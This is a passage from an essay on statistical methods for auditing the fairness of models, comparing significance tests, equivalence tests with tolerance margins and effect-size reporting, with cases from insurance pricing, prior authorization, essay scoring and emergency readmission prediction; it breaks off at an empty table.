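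The comparison with a criminal court is also flawed. The prosecution gathers evidence against a defendant, but a developer that audits its own model decides how much evidence there will be. And a court that acquits someone for lack of proof does not certify that the person is innocent.

Cherian and Candès reject the ranking of errors behind the pass rule. They consider a false certificate of fairness more serious than a false flag, so they hold certificates to a stricter standard. When flagging groups in COMPAS, they accept that up to 10% of the flags may be false on average. When issuing certificates, they require all the stated limits on the gaps to hold at once with 95% confidence. Such a certificate bounds the size of the gap, which a non-significant result alone does not.

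### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges of students' answers

One audit shows how easily treating a non-significant result as a pass can lead to a claim that bias is absent. *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models from 2022 and 2023 that are now several generations old. Each prompt described two students competing for a mathematics award and listed their answers to 20 multiple-choice questions from a US test for fourth-graders. The students always had the same total score but, unless it was perfect, they usually got different questions right.

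The prompts signalled race only through first names. One student had a name common among Black Americans, such as Latoya, and the other had a name common among white Americans, such as Susan. The audit sent 2,000 prompts to each model and swapped the answers and the order of the names so neither group had an advantage. A model with no racial preference would choose the Black student about half the time.

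GPT-3.5 picked the Black student in 1,061 of the 1,596 cases (66.5%) in which it chose a student. When asked to explain its choice, GPT-3.5 withdrew the choice more than 90% of the time. GPT-4 picked the Black student 291 times and the white student 276 times (p = 0.557). The paper describes this result as "no detectable bias" and later states that GPT-4 appears to have performed the task "without bias".

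GPT-4 chose the Black student 51.3% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 55%. This rules out a preference as strong as GPT-3.5's, so the data support the paper's claim that GPT-4 was less biased on this task. But the interval is also consistent with a preference of 55 to 45 for Black students, or 53 to 47 for white students. A school system that used the model for thousands of awards might care about a bias of either size.

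The interval is wide partly because GPT-4 declined to choose in 1,433 of the 2,000 prompts, including all 500 in which both students had perfect scores. Declining is a sensible response to a tie, but it left only 567 choices to test. If GPT-4 had picked the Black student in 53% of its choices, the p-value would have been about 0.007 with 2,000 choices and 0.15 with 567. A model that often declines to answer can therefore pass more easily, although nobody made the sample small on purpose.

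### A revised method that tolerates small gaps

The successor to the certificate, which Tang and colleagues published in October 2026, no longer tests for a gap of exactly zero. The auditor decides in advance which direction of gap would be harmful and how large a gap to tolerate. Counting gaps in the harmful direction as positive, the null hypothesis is

0 ≤ gap ≤ tolerance

With enough data, a test of exact equality will reject a model over a trivial gap. Allowing a tolerance for small gaps prevents this, but the null hypothesis is still that the model complies, so weak evidence still favours the developer.

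For example, in their analysis of COMPAS, they find a violation in the positive predictive value for Black defendants when the tolerance is 1 percentage point, but not when it is 3 points. The observed gap is 3.8 points, but the data don't prove that the true gap exceeds 3.

The method requires the comparison score to have negligible error, and a score from only 854 white defendants doesn't meet that condition. Including the error would lower the 95% lower bound on the gap to about 0.6 points, so the gap would no longer count as a violation at the 1-point tolerance either.

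Tang and colleagues offer separate procedures for two purposes. One of them, violation certification, is for formal findings, where a false accusation would be harmful. It limits false findings to about 5% when the true gap is exactly at the tolerance, and to fewer when the gap is smaller. It also gives a lower bound on the gap. A certificate in the February paper was a finding that a model is fair, whereas here it is a finding that a model's gap exceeds the tolerance.

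Sensitivity screening is for early warnings, where missing a violation may be worse than raising an extra alert. It splits a subgroup's cases in half and pairs each case in one half with a case in the other. The differences between paired scores average zero whatever the size of the gap, while the sums of paired scores reflect its size. The procedure always uses the differences and adds the sums only if they indicate a gap clearly above the tolerance. Even when the gap is well within the tolerance, the differences alone trigger an alert about 5% of the time.

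One simulation divided 1,000 cases among 26 subgroups, or about 38 each. The scores had a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance was 0.25. The table compares violation certification with the more sensitive of the two screening procedures, after a correction for the number of subgroups.

| True gap in every subgroup | Result | Violation certification | Sensitivity screening |
|---|---|---|---|
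| 0 | Audits with at least one false flag | 0% | 30% |
| 0.25, exactly at the tolerance | Audits with at least one false flag | 5% | 90% |
| 0.45, above the tolerance | Share of violations found | 12% | 46% |

If an auditor treated every subgroup without a certified violation as a pass, 88% of the subgroups in the last row would pass despite having gaps almost twice the tolerance. Screening finds many more of these violations but still misses over half, and it raises false flags so often that an alert can only justify further investigation. Tang and colleagues say that an alert is not a formal finding of a violation.

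They also say that building a powerful screening procedure with the two hypotheses swapped "remains technically challenging". Under such a test, the model would pass only if the data showed that its gap was within the tolerance, and a developer who collected fewer cases would find it harder to pass.

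## The case for requiring evidence that gaps are small

An equivalence test swaps the two hypotheses, and a simple version for a single gap has existed since the 1980s. Its null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as a tolerance margin, the largest gap the auditor will accept as negligible.

### A test from drug regulation

To sell a generic copy of a drug, a company has to show that the body absorbs the copy and the original to about the same extent. A non-significant difference would be poor proof, because the company could get one by testing only a few volunteers. In 1987 the statistician Donald Schuirmann compared two better methods. The power approach accepts a non-significant result if the study had high power to detect a difference that mattered. The other method uses a pair of one-sided tests and is now known as TOST. Huang and Hooker credit Schuirmann with introducing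 it to drug regulation.

The earlier audit of 200 patients showed that a model can pass under the power approach even though its shortfall may still be larger than the one the test was designed to detect. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide for clinical researchers, say that equivalence tests have superseded the power approach.

If δ is the tolerance margin, a gap can be too large in two ways, and each has its own null hypothesis:

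- true gap ≤ −δ (the model serves the subgroup worse, by at least the margin)
- true gap ≥ +δ (the model serves the subgroup better, by at least the margin)

The auditor tests each with a t statistic like the one in the ordinary test, but measures the distance from the edge of the margin instead of from zero:

t(lower) = (observed gap + δ) / (s / √n)

t(upper) = (observed gap − δ) / (s / √n)

With a 5% cut-off and a large sample, the analyst rejects the first hypothesis if t(lower) is above 1.645 and the second if t(upper) is below −1.645. The model passes only if the analyst rejects both.

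A 90% confidence interval for the gap gives the same answer as the two one-sided tests: the model passes if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. The level is 90% because each test is run at the 5% level, so the interval leaves out 5% at each end. The risk of a false pass is still at most 5%, because the true gap cannot be both below −δ and above +δ.

A pass means the gap is probably smaller than the margin, but the model may still be slightly worse for the subgroup. Harms and Lakens point out that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the entire population.

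### Four invented audits

The table applies the test to four invented audits. In each, the auditor treats the overall score of 0.80 as fixed, the standard deviation is 0.4, and the margin is 5 percentage points. Gaps and intervals are in percentage points.

| Cases | Observed gap | p-value for a gap of zero | t(lower) | t(upper) | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | −0.88 | −9.5 to +9.5 | Unresolved |
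| 1,000 | −2 | 0.11 | 2.37 | −5.53 | −4.1 to +0.1 | Equivalent |
| 20,000 | −1 | 0.0004 | 14.1 | −21.2 | −1.5 to −0.5 | Equivalent |
| 200 | −10 | 0.0005 | −1.77 | −5.30 | −14.7 to −5.3 | Outside the margin |

In the first audit, the subgroup's score equals the overall score, so the ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 1. But the data are consistent with a shortfall of 9 points, so the model does not pass. In the second audit, the subgroup scores below the overall score and the p-value is much lower, but there are enough cases to rule out a gap of 5 points.

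Testing for a gap of zero gives the same t statistic in the third and fourth audits, about −3.54, so an ordinary test would flag both models. But the third model's shortfall is about a point, while the fourth's is at least 5 points and perhaps almost 15. The third model would also fail under the power approach, because its gap is statistically significant.

The fourth result depends on the confidence level. A 95% interval would run from −15.6 to −4.4 points and cross the edge of the margin, which would leave that audit unresolved too. The auditor therefore has to choose both the confidence level and the margin before seeing the data.

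An auditor concerned only with subgroups that a model serves worse can drop the second null hypothesis and test only whether the gap is −δ or lower. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. The model passes if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −δ. All four results above stay the same, but the two tests differ when a model does much better for a subgroup. If the 200 cases in the last audit had shown a gap of +10 points, the model would fail the equivalence test and pass the non-inferiority test.

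### How much data a pass requires

With the same margin and standard deviation, an audit needs about 550 cases from a subgroup to have an 80% chance of passing a model whose true gap is zero. If the true gap is −2 points, it needs about 1,100, because that gap is only 3 points from the edge of the margin. At −4 points, it needs about 9,900. An ordinary t-test needs about 500 cases to detect a 5-point gap with 80% power.

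The required number of cases is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin to 2.5 points raises the number for a two-sided test from about 550 to 2,200. A non-inferiority test needs only about 400 cases when the true gap is zero, because chance can cause a failure on one side only. Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula accounts for only one edge of the margin, so it also gives about 400 for the two-sided test. With 400 cases, that test would pass a model with no gap only about 60% of the time.

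With fewer than about 175 cases, a pass is impossible, because the 90% interval would extend past the margin even if the observed gap were exactly zero. In *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, Shieh (2021) finds the same kind of limit in tests of whether two quantities are almost uncorrelated. Passing requires a sample of at least 279 with a margin of 0.10 on the correlation, and at least 1,091 with a margin of 0.05.

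Shieh regards this as a defect and proposes a test that small samples can pass. Its cut-offs are set so that a model whose true gap is at the edge of the margin passes 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. In a small audit, a pass would be almost no evidence that the gap was small. With 50 cases and a continuous score of the same spread, a model would pass only if the observed gap were within about half a point of zero. That would happen about 7% of the time if there were no true gap and 5% of the time if the gap were 5 points.

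The next table shows how often a model would pass under each rule. It uses the same margin and standard deviation, and the shortfall is exactly 5 points.

| Cases | t-test, no gap | t-test, 5-point shortfall | Equivalence test, no gap | Equivalence test, 5-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 95% | 58% | 9% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

Under the presumption of compliance, a developer with a biased model gains by testing fewer people. An equivalence test removes that advantage and gives the developer of a fair model a strong reason to collect more data. Huang and Hooker argue that the burden of proof belongs with the firm because it controls the system. They add that firms with fair systems also benefit, because an equivalence test on a very large dataset can confirm that a trivial gap is within the tolerance instead of flagging it.

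Under this requirement, developers with a fair model can fail because they cannot find enough cases. The hospital with 50 patients over age 80 could not pass at a 5-point margin, however good its model was. Passing is even harder when an audit requires it for every subgroup.

### Car insurance in Illinois

Huang and Hooker built an audit procedure with three possible verdicts around the equivalence test. A model passes if the confidence interval lies entirely within the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. If the interval crosses an edge of the margin, the verdict is "Insufficient Information", which does not count as a pass. The firm must then collect more data or follow an escalation procedure that the auditor set out in advance.

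They tried it on the 34 Illinois car insurers. Here the gap is a difference in price, not accuracy. The data are quotes in 923 zip codes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. In the 104 zip codes where at least half of residents are not white, the average quote was $482 a year, compared with $356 elsewhere. That is 35% more, although insurance losses per vehicle were only 12% higher there, according to the state's figures.

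Some of the difference may therefore reflect risk. Huang and Hooker used regression to compare zip codes with similar losses, and also allowed for whether a zip code was in Chicago. Every insurer still charged more in the mostly non-white zip codes, by between $34 and $158 a year. They set the margin at 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, following a draft Colorado regulation. All 34 insurers failed, and even the smallest lower end of their intervals, about $28, was above the margin.

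Ordinary regression standard errors were unsuitable for this calculation because they assume that prices vary randomly around the fitted line, whereas an insurer's algorithm always gives the same quote for the same customer and address. The apparent random error is the mismatch between a simple regression and a complicated pricing formula, which can be larger in some kinds of zip code than in others. Huang and Hooker therefore used a "sandwich" estimator, which calculates the uncertainty from the actual pattern of mismatches. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones, and for 14 insurers they differed by more than 15%.

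An overstated standard error helps the developer when non-rejection counts as a pass, but an equivalence test is easier to pass with an understated one, because the interval is then too narrow. The correction changed no verdicts in Illinois, where the gaps were large enough to fail with or without it.

The choice of margin mattered much more. Huang and Hooker also required the ratio between the two prices to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. On that margin alone, 17 of the 34 insurers would pass, 9 would fail and 8 would get "Insufficient Information". The 17 include two companies that charged about $74 a year more in mostly non-white zip codes. Huang and Hooker write that no interval approaches the limit of this wider margin, but their full results show eight intervals crossing it and nine beyond it.

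The data have several weaknesses. They cover zip codes, not individual customers, and the racial make-up of each zip code comes from the census. The loss figures date from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes date from 2017. The insurance industry objected to the original analysis of these data because the loss figures are averages for the state's insurers, not each company's own experience. Legitimate pricing factors left out of the regression could also explain part of the gap.

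### A company's audit of its own system

Anterior, a US company, used a tolerance margin to audit software that it sells to health insurers. The software handles prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. It uses large language models to compare a patient's records with the insurer's criteria, then either recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer.

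Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. They counted every disagreement as an error. They did not compare approval rates, because medical criteria can properly differ by age and sex. They set a margin of 5 percentage points in either direction and required the 95% interval, not just the 90% one, to lie inside it.

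| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −0.5 | −1.7 to +0.7 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −0.5 | −1.7 to +0.7 |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | +0.1 | −2.6 to +2.8 |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −0.6 | −4.8 to +3.7 |

None of the differences is significant, so an auditor who treated non-rejection as a pass would have cleared the software on all four. Selvaraj and colleagues cleared it on the first three and called the result for race inconclusive. The interval for race in the table barely fits inside the margin. When they adjusted for the differing criteria and for one other characteristic at a time, all three adjusted intervals crossed an edge of the margin, and one ran from −5.8 to +4.7. The records stated a patient's race in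 only 13% of cases.

That caution is partly due to the stricter interval. A rough conversion suggests that 90% intervals would have fitted inside the margin in all three adjusted comparisons, though barely, so the model would probably have passed under the usual rule.

The 5-point margin is generous. Selvaraj and colleagues justify it only by describing 5 points as the smallest difference considered material in this kind of work. The software's error rate is only about 6%, so one group's error rate could be almost 11%, nearly twice the other's, and still be within the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the results for sex and age would still pass, but the result for socioeconomic status would not.

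Counting all disagreements together could also hide a difference between groups. An error can be a wrong approval or an unnecessary referral to a human reviewer, but only an unnecessary referral delays a patient's treatment. If the software made more unnecessary referrals for one group and more wrong approvals for another, the two groups could have equal error rates while the first waited longer for care.

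### The objection to the margin

The Illinois and Anterior audits show why critics distrust equivalence tests. Someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, because that can't be calculated. If the developer decides, it can choose a margin that its model will meet. In the four invented audits, raising the margin from 5 to 10 points would turn the unresolved audit of 50 cases into a pass. With a margin of 15 points, all four models would pass, including the one with a 10-point shortfall.

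A developer that could choose the margin after seeing the data could always pass by setting it just beyond the far end of the interval. Huang and Hooker therefore require the auditor to fix the margin, the measure and the comparison groups before examining the data. This stops a developer from fitting the margin to the result, but the developer could still choose a lax margin at the start.

Defenders of this requirement can reply that an ordinary t-test also has a margin, set by the sample size rather than chosen by anyone. With 50 cases and a standard deviation of 0.4, a model passes if its observed gap is less than about 11 points. With 20,000 cases, the margin is about half a point. An auditor who reports only that the result was non-significant never has to defend the margin, whereas a stated margin of 11 points would attract immediate objections.

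One way to justify a margin, used in medicine, is to ask the people affected. Harms and Lakens give the example of lower back pain, which patients rate by marking a line 100 millimetres long. Researchers treat 9 millimetres as the smallest difference that matters, because at that point patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal".

Even a well-supported margin can be disputed, because two reasonable accounts of what matters to patients can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In Harms and Lakens's invented trial of meditation for back pain, the two groups differ by 1.9 millimetres, which is not significant but is equivalent at the 9-millimetre margin. However, they plan the trial's size using a different smallest worthwhile effect, 0.3 standard deviations or about 4.5 millimetres, which they attribute to discussions with experts. At that margin, and with the strict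 1% cut-off they chose, the trial would narrowly fail to show equivalence.

An auditor can make a similar argument by working out the consequences of a gap. In the hospital example, a 5-point shortfall in accuracy means five more wrong predictions for every 100 patients over 80. The hospital might reasonably accept that if a wrong prediction leads to an unneeded phone call, but 5 points may be far too many if a wrong prediction leads to sending home a patient who needed more care. Huang and Hooker concede that they took their margins from existing proposals, and they call for future work to derive margins from the cost to consumers.

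Reporting results for several margins also limits the developer's freedom to choose a margin that suits the model. The smallest margin at which a model would pass is set by the end of its 90% interval farther from zero. For the four invented audits, these margins are 9.5, 4.1, 1.5 and 14.7 points. A reader who thinks 5 points is too lenient can see that the third model would also pass at 2 points but the second would not.

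### Margins set by law

A regulator could make the decision instead of the developer. The best-known candidate in US law is the four-fifths rule for hiring, which generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

Auditors usually apply the rule to the observed rates without accounting for chance, so it is not an equivalence test. If a tool has a 50% chance of selecting each applicant in two groups of 20, the ratio of the observed selection rates will fall below 80% about 46% of the time. The ratio can also exceed 80% by chance when the tool favours one group. An auditor can account for chance by requiring the whole confidence interval for the ratio to lie above 80%, as Huang and Hooker's second margin does.

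The four-fifths threshold also doesn't transfer well from selection rates to accuracy. If a model is 80% accurate for one group, it could meet the standard with 64% accuracy for another, a 16-point gap. Its error rate would then be 36% for the second group, almost twice the 20% for the first.

The rule's legal standing weakened in 2026. In June the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The federal personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the removal had limited practical impact on private employers.

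The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has also moved to withdraw the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the agency had not yet issued a final rule but projected final action in November 2026, with the change taking effect in January 2027. Other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines in their own way.

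New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give the required notices. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* lists the law among current legal requirements and notes that such laws give little guidance on how to judge an audit's evidence.

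Colorado's 2023 draft regulation for life insurance sets a 5% limit on racial differences, but its first step is a significance test. A model passes at that step if no difference is significant, and the regulator compares only significant differences with the limit. An insurer with few customers could therefore pass with a gap well above 5%. Huang and Hooker's procedure keeps the 5% figure and removes the first step.

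### Whether one threshold can serve every population

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* argues that regulators should not publish a single threshold, at least for decisions that vary from place to place. The paper measures disparity by pairing people with similar qualifications who live in different neighbourhoods. A pair adds to the score if the person in the neighbourhood with more members of the protected group gets the worse outcome. Some pairs will turn out this way by chance, so even a fair system scores above zero, by an amount that depends on who lives where.

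The researchers simulated cities to test how often an auditor would wrongly flag fair systems by using a threshold set for a different kind of city. They set the threshold so that 5% of fair systems would exceed it in cities where outcomes didn't cluster by neighbourhood. They then applied it to fair systems in cities where outcomes did cluster, for legitimate reasons such as local job markets. There, 21.0% of fair systems exceeded the threshold when the auditor knew each area's true make-up and each person's true qualifications, and 9.2% did when the auditor had to estimate them. Calculating a new threshold for each city reduced these rates to 6.2% and 3.4%.

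The borrowed threshold of 0.0441 would have produced opposite errors in two of the simulated cities. In the first, it would have flagged a fair system that scored 0.0468, although fair systems there average 0.0455. In the second, it would have passed an unfair system that scored 0.0405, although fair systems there average only 0.0363. Larger samples did not solve the problem. With 1,600 residents per city, the threshold still flagged 17.8% of fair systems.

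This is a serious objection to fixed limits on an observed score, but it is weaker against a tolerance margin on a true gap in accuracy. When a model is equally accurate for every subgroup, the true gap is zero in every population, and the confidence interval allows for the chance variation in each audit. An auditor in a new city would calculate a new interval and could keep the same margin.

The objection is partly right, because a margin can be reasonable in one population and lax in another. A five-point gap matters much more if a model is wrong 6% of the time than if it is wrong 40% of the time. Subgroups may also differ in how hard their cases are. A model could look less accurate for a subgroup in one hospital simply because that hospital treats the subgroup's most complicated patients. Selvaraj and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by comparing patients whose cases fell under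 the same medical criteria.

The paper proposes standardising the procedure rather than the number. Before anyone examines the outcomes, the regulator would consult experts and the people affected, then declare who counts as comparable and which differences between places are legitimate. The auditor would record those decisions in a time-stamped plan and report the verdict under slightly stricter and looser versions of them. A regulator could set tolerance margins in the same way.

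Even after recalibration, the paper's test has the null hypothesis that the system is fair, so it is still not an equivalence test. At the level of unfairness the researchers simulated, the recalibrated audit detected only 22.4% of unfair systems when it had to estimate the local conditions. They conclude that a failure to reject is weak evidence of fairness and that auditors should report it as such.

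## The case for reporting the size of gaps without a verdict

Significance tests and equivalence tests both end in a verdict. An auditor can instead publish each subgroup's gap, its confidence interval and the number of cases it is based on, then leave the decision to the hospital, school or regulator that has to make it.

The main argument for reporting gaps without a verdict is that the acceptable gap depends on the use, as the hospital example showed, and the auditor may not know how each hospital will use the model. A single pass or fail could be right for one hospital and wrong for another.

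### The debate over the cut-off

The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values (Wasserstein and Lazar) supports part of this view. It says that a p-value doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect, and that nobody should base a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It also acknowledges that practical decisions often have to be yes or no, and lists confidence intervals among the methods that some statisticians use alongside or instead of p-values.

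In *Abandon Statistical Significance*, McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) argue that researchers should drop the cut-off and weigh the p-value alongside earlier evidence, data quality, and real-world costs and benefits. One reason they give is that a cut-off puts similar results into opposite categories. Suppose an audit finds a gap of −6 points in one subgroup (standard error 2.5, p = 0.02) and −5 points in another (standard error 3, p = 0.10). An auditor using the 0.05 cut-off would report a problem only for the first subgroup, although the gaps differ by just one point.

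The campaign peaked in March 2019. Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019), in *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, gathered more than 800 signatories for a comment in *Nature*. Wasserstein, Schirm and Lazar (2019), in *Moving to a World Beyond "p < 0.05"*, urged researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant". They also warned against using a confidence interval only to check whether it contains zero, which amounts to a significance test.

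Ioannidis (2019), in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses*, replied that science needs statistical significance as a filter to avoid "drowning in noise". Amrhein, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Abandoning statistical significance is both sensible and practical*, answered that the filter adds noise because p-values vary a great deal from sample to sample. They also pointed out that the journal *Epidemiology* banned statistical significance in 1990 and is now a leader in its field. That is weak evidence, since a journal can succeed for many other reasons.

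Results are less encouraging in sports science, where some researchers replaced significance tests with "magnitude-based inference", which describes effects in phrases such as "likely beneficial". *Systematic review of the use of "magnitude-based inference" in sports science* found that the method had led researchers to overly optimistic conclusions and had encouraged small studies. The reviewers concluded that moving researchers away from significance tests does not improve their statistical practice. But magnitude-based inference still gives verdicts, in softer words, so its record counts more against vague labels than against a plain table of gaps and intervals.

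Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, offer one of the fullest defences of testing. They agree that a non-significant result is not evidence for the null hypothesis, and they endorse reporting a confidence interval with the p-value. But they object that a claim is not tested unless someone specifies in advance which results would count against it.

Scott Harkonen, head of the drug company InterMune, announced that a drug for a fatal lung disease improved survival. He played down the trial's non-significant main result and didn't mention that the benefit applied only to a subgroup he had found by searching the data. A court convicted him of wire fraud, and on appeal his defenders cited the 2016 statement in his support. A developer auditing its own model could be just as selective if nobody fixed the subgroups and measures beforehand.

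The president of the American Statistical Association set up a task force because readers might mistake the 2019 editorial for official policy. In the *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, the members defended significance tests and wrote that thresholds help "when actions are required". They added that researchers should base a threshold on the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. A routine threshold of 0.05 reflects neither. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) also rejects a single threshold for every purpose but asks investigators to set suitable ones in advance. Reporting confidence intervals doesn't entirely remove the choice, because they also require an error level, as *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) points out.

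In an audit, the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Wasserstein, Schirm and Lazar want researchers to decide and state, before collecting data, what size of effect would be meaningful, because "Afterwards is just too late". An auditor can do this without issuing a pass or a fail.

### Four measures of a gap

An auditor who reports the size of a gap has to choose an effect size. For a score that is a proportion, such as accuracy, let p be the subgroup's score and q the score it is compared with. The simplest measures are

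raw difference = p − q

ratio = p / q

The raw difference between two scores, p and q, measures the gap in absolute terms, and their ratio measures it in relative terms. An auditor can also take the ratio of the error rates, (1 − p) / (1 − q), which often gives a very different impression.

For numerical scores, such as essay grades, a raw difference may mean little to someone who doesn't know the scale. The standardized mean difference divides it by the typical spread of individual scores:

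standardized mean difference = (subgroup mean − comparison mean) / pooled s

pooled s = √(((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two groups, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a similar measure for proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √q

The arcsine, in radians, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where proportions vary less by chance. With the same number of cases, a given h is therefore about equally easy to detect anywhere on the scale.

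The table applies these measures to four invented pairs of accuracies.

| Comparison group | Subgroup | Raw difference (points) | Ratio of accuracies | Ratio of error rates | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | −2 | 0.98 | 2.0 | −0.12 |
| 60% | 58% | −2 | 0.97 | 1.05 | −0.04 |
| 99.9% | 99% | −0.9 | 0.99 | 10 | −0.14 |
| 85% | 75% | −10 | 0.88 | 1.7 | −0.25 |

The first two pairs have the same raw difference, but the subgroup has twice as many errors in the first and only 5% more in the second. The second pair is slightly more unequal, however, when measured by the ratio of accuracies. In the third pair, the subgroup has ten times the error rate, yet the raw difference is the smallest in the table.

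The best measure depends on the decision. A hospital that needs staff to correct the model's mistakes will want the raw difference, because 2 points means 200 extra errors among 10,000 patients. Someone in the subgroup may care more that their risk of an error is double. If the auditor publishes both accuracies, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

Cohen suggested that values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 could count as small, medium and large, for both h and the standardized mean difference. He meant these labels as a fallback for researchers with no better guide. By his values, a tenfold difference in errors can fall below "small". The labels also don't reflect how serious an error is or how many people it affects.

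A standardized difference can also change when the effect on people stays the same. If a model marks one subgroup's essays half a point too low, the standardized difference is 0.5 when grades have a standard deviation of 1 point and 0.25 when the standard deviation is 2 points.

### Standardized differences in essay scoring

Developers of automated essay scorers routinely use standardized differences to compare the machine's grades with human ones. A common guideline is that the two averages should differ by no more than 0.15 standard deviations.

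Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, applied this check to XLNet, a 2019 language model far less capable than current ones. They trained it on human-graded persuasive essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, then tested it on 10,356 others. Its average grade was 0.01 standard deviations below the human average. The difference exceeded the guideline on three of the 15 essay topics, one of which had only seven test essays.

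The overall figure doesn't measure differences between subgroups, so Kwako and Ormerod also compared students who had received the same score from human graders. XLNet's grades favoured girls over boys by 0.06 standard deviations and White students over Black students by 0.07. Both differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gaps for economically disadvantaged students and English learners were larger, at −0.10 each, but neither was significant. An audit that listed only significant gaps would have left out the two largest. The standard error for English learners was 0.04, so their true gap could plausibly be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

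Kwako and Ormerod called the effects small but warned that small differences can affect many students in a large assessment and can keep some from graduating if it is a school-leaving exam. A rough calculation supports the warning. If grades follow a bell curve and the pass mark is at the average, lowering a group's grades by 0.07 standard deviations would cause about 3 more of every 100 students in that group to fail.

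The size of a gap doesn't show what caused it. Human graders may be biased, as Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge, so a scorer whose grades differ from theirs could be fairer. Comparing students with the same human grade can also create a gap, because those grades are noisy. If one group writes less well on average, its members who received a 4 are more likely to have been graded generously. A scorer that measured writing ability equally well for both groups would then tend to give those students slightly lower grades than other students with a 4.

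### A verdict added afterwards

An author can publish every number this view requires and still add an unsupported verdict. *Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts which patients will return to a Shanghai hospital's emergency department within 72 hours. The paper reports results from 42,957 test visits, including each subgroup's size, return rate and scores, with confidence intervals. The table shows the results by age. The last column, the share of non-returning patients whom the model wrongly flagged, is calculated from the published figures.

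| Age | Cases | Patients who returned | Accuracy (95% interval) | Returns the model caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–40 | 13,301 | 6.5% | 83.9% (83.2–84.6) | 82.8% | 16% |
| 41–65 | 12,100 | 12.9% | 79.9% (79.1–80.7) | 81.4% | 20% |
| Over 65 | 17,556 | 27.4% | 66.4% (65.7–67.1) | 80.5% | 39% |

Fan and colleagues described the 17.5-point difference between the youngest and oldest groups as "within clinically acceptable limits". They also divided the standard deviation of the subgroup accuracies by their mean and called the result for age, 10.4%, "acceptable". They set no threshold for either judgment in their methods section.

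The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 16.5 to 18.5 points, so chance does not explain it. The model makes twice as many errors for patients over 65 as for those under 41, but Cohen's h is only about −0.41, between "small" and "medium".

The model is worse at telling which older patients will return, perhaps because their cases are harder. Older patients return four times as often, but that doesn't directly explain the gap. If patients over 65 returned as rarely as the youngest group, and the model still caught the same share of their returns and raised false alarms at the same rate, its accuracy for them would fall to about 62%. If the model were simply quicker to flag older patients, it would raise more false alarms but should also catch more returns, and it catches slightly fewer.

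Whether that is acceptable depends on what a false alarm leads to. Fan and colleagues suggest that flagged patients could receive clearer instructions, advice on medication and follow-up appointments. In that case, a false alarm would mainly mean some unneeded attention. Flagged patients over 65 are also more likely to return than those under 41 (44% against 26%). If the hospital instead kept flagged patients for longer, a false-alarm rate of 39% would be a heavy burden on older people. The verdict may be defensible, but it needed this kind of argument.

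Supporters of reporting without a verdict can point out that readers can challenge the conclusion only because Fan and colleagues published the numbers. Readers can also use the case counts to check other results, since subgroup accuracies, weighted by size, should average to the overall accuracy of 75.6%. The accuracies for the age groups do, but those for the four levels of urgency average 82.6% and those for the five types of diagnosis average 78.1%, so some of these figures must be wrong.

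Few readers will do such calculations, though, and the study's abstract says only that subgroup analysis "confirmed consistent performance". So publishing the numbers doesn't protect people from a convenient verdict the way a tolerance margin fixed in advance can.

### A row that a reader can interpret

The hypothetical row below shows figures for the 50 hospital patients over 80 in a test set of 1,000, with figures for the other 950 in brackets.

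| Subgroup | Cases | Readmitted | Accuracy | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Readmissions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
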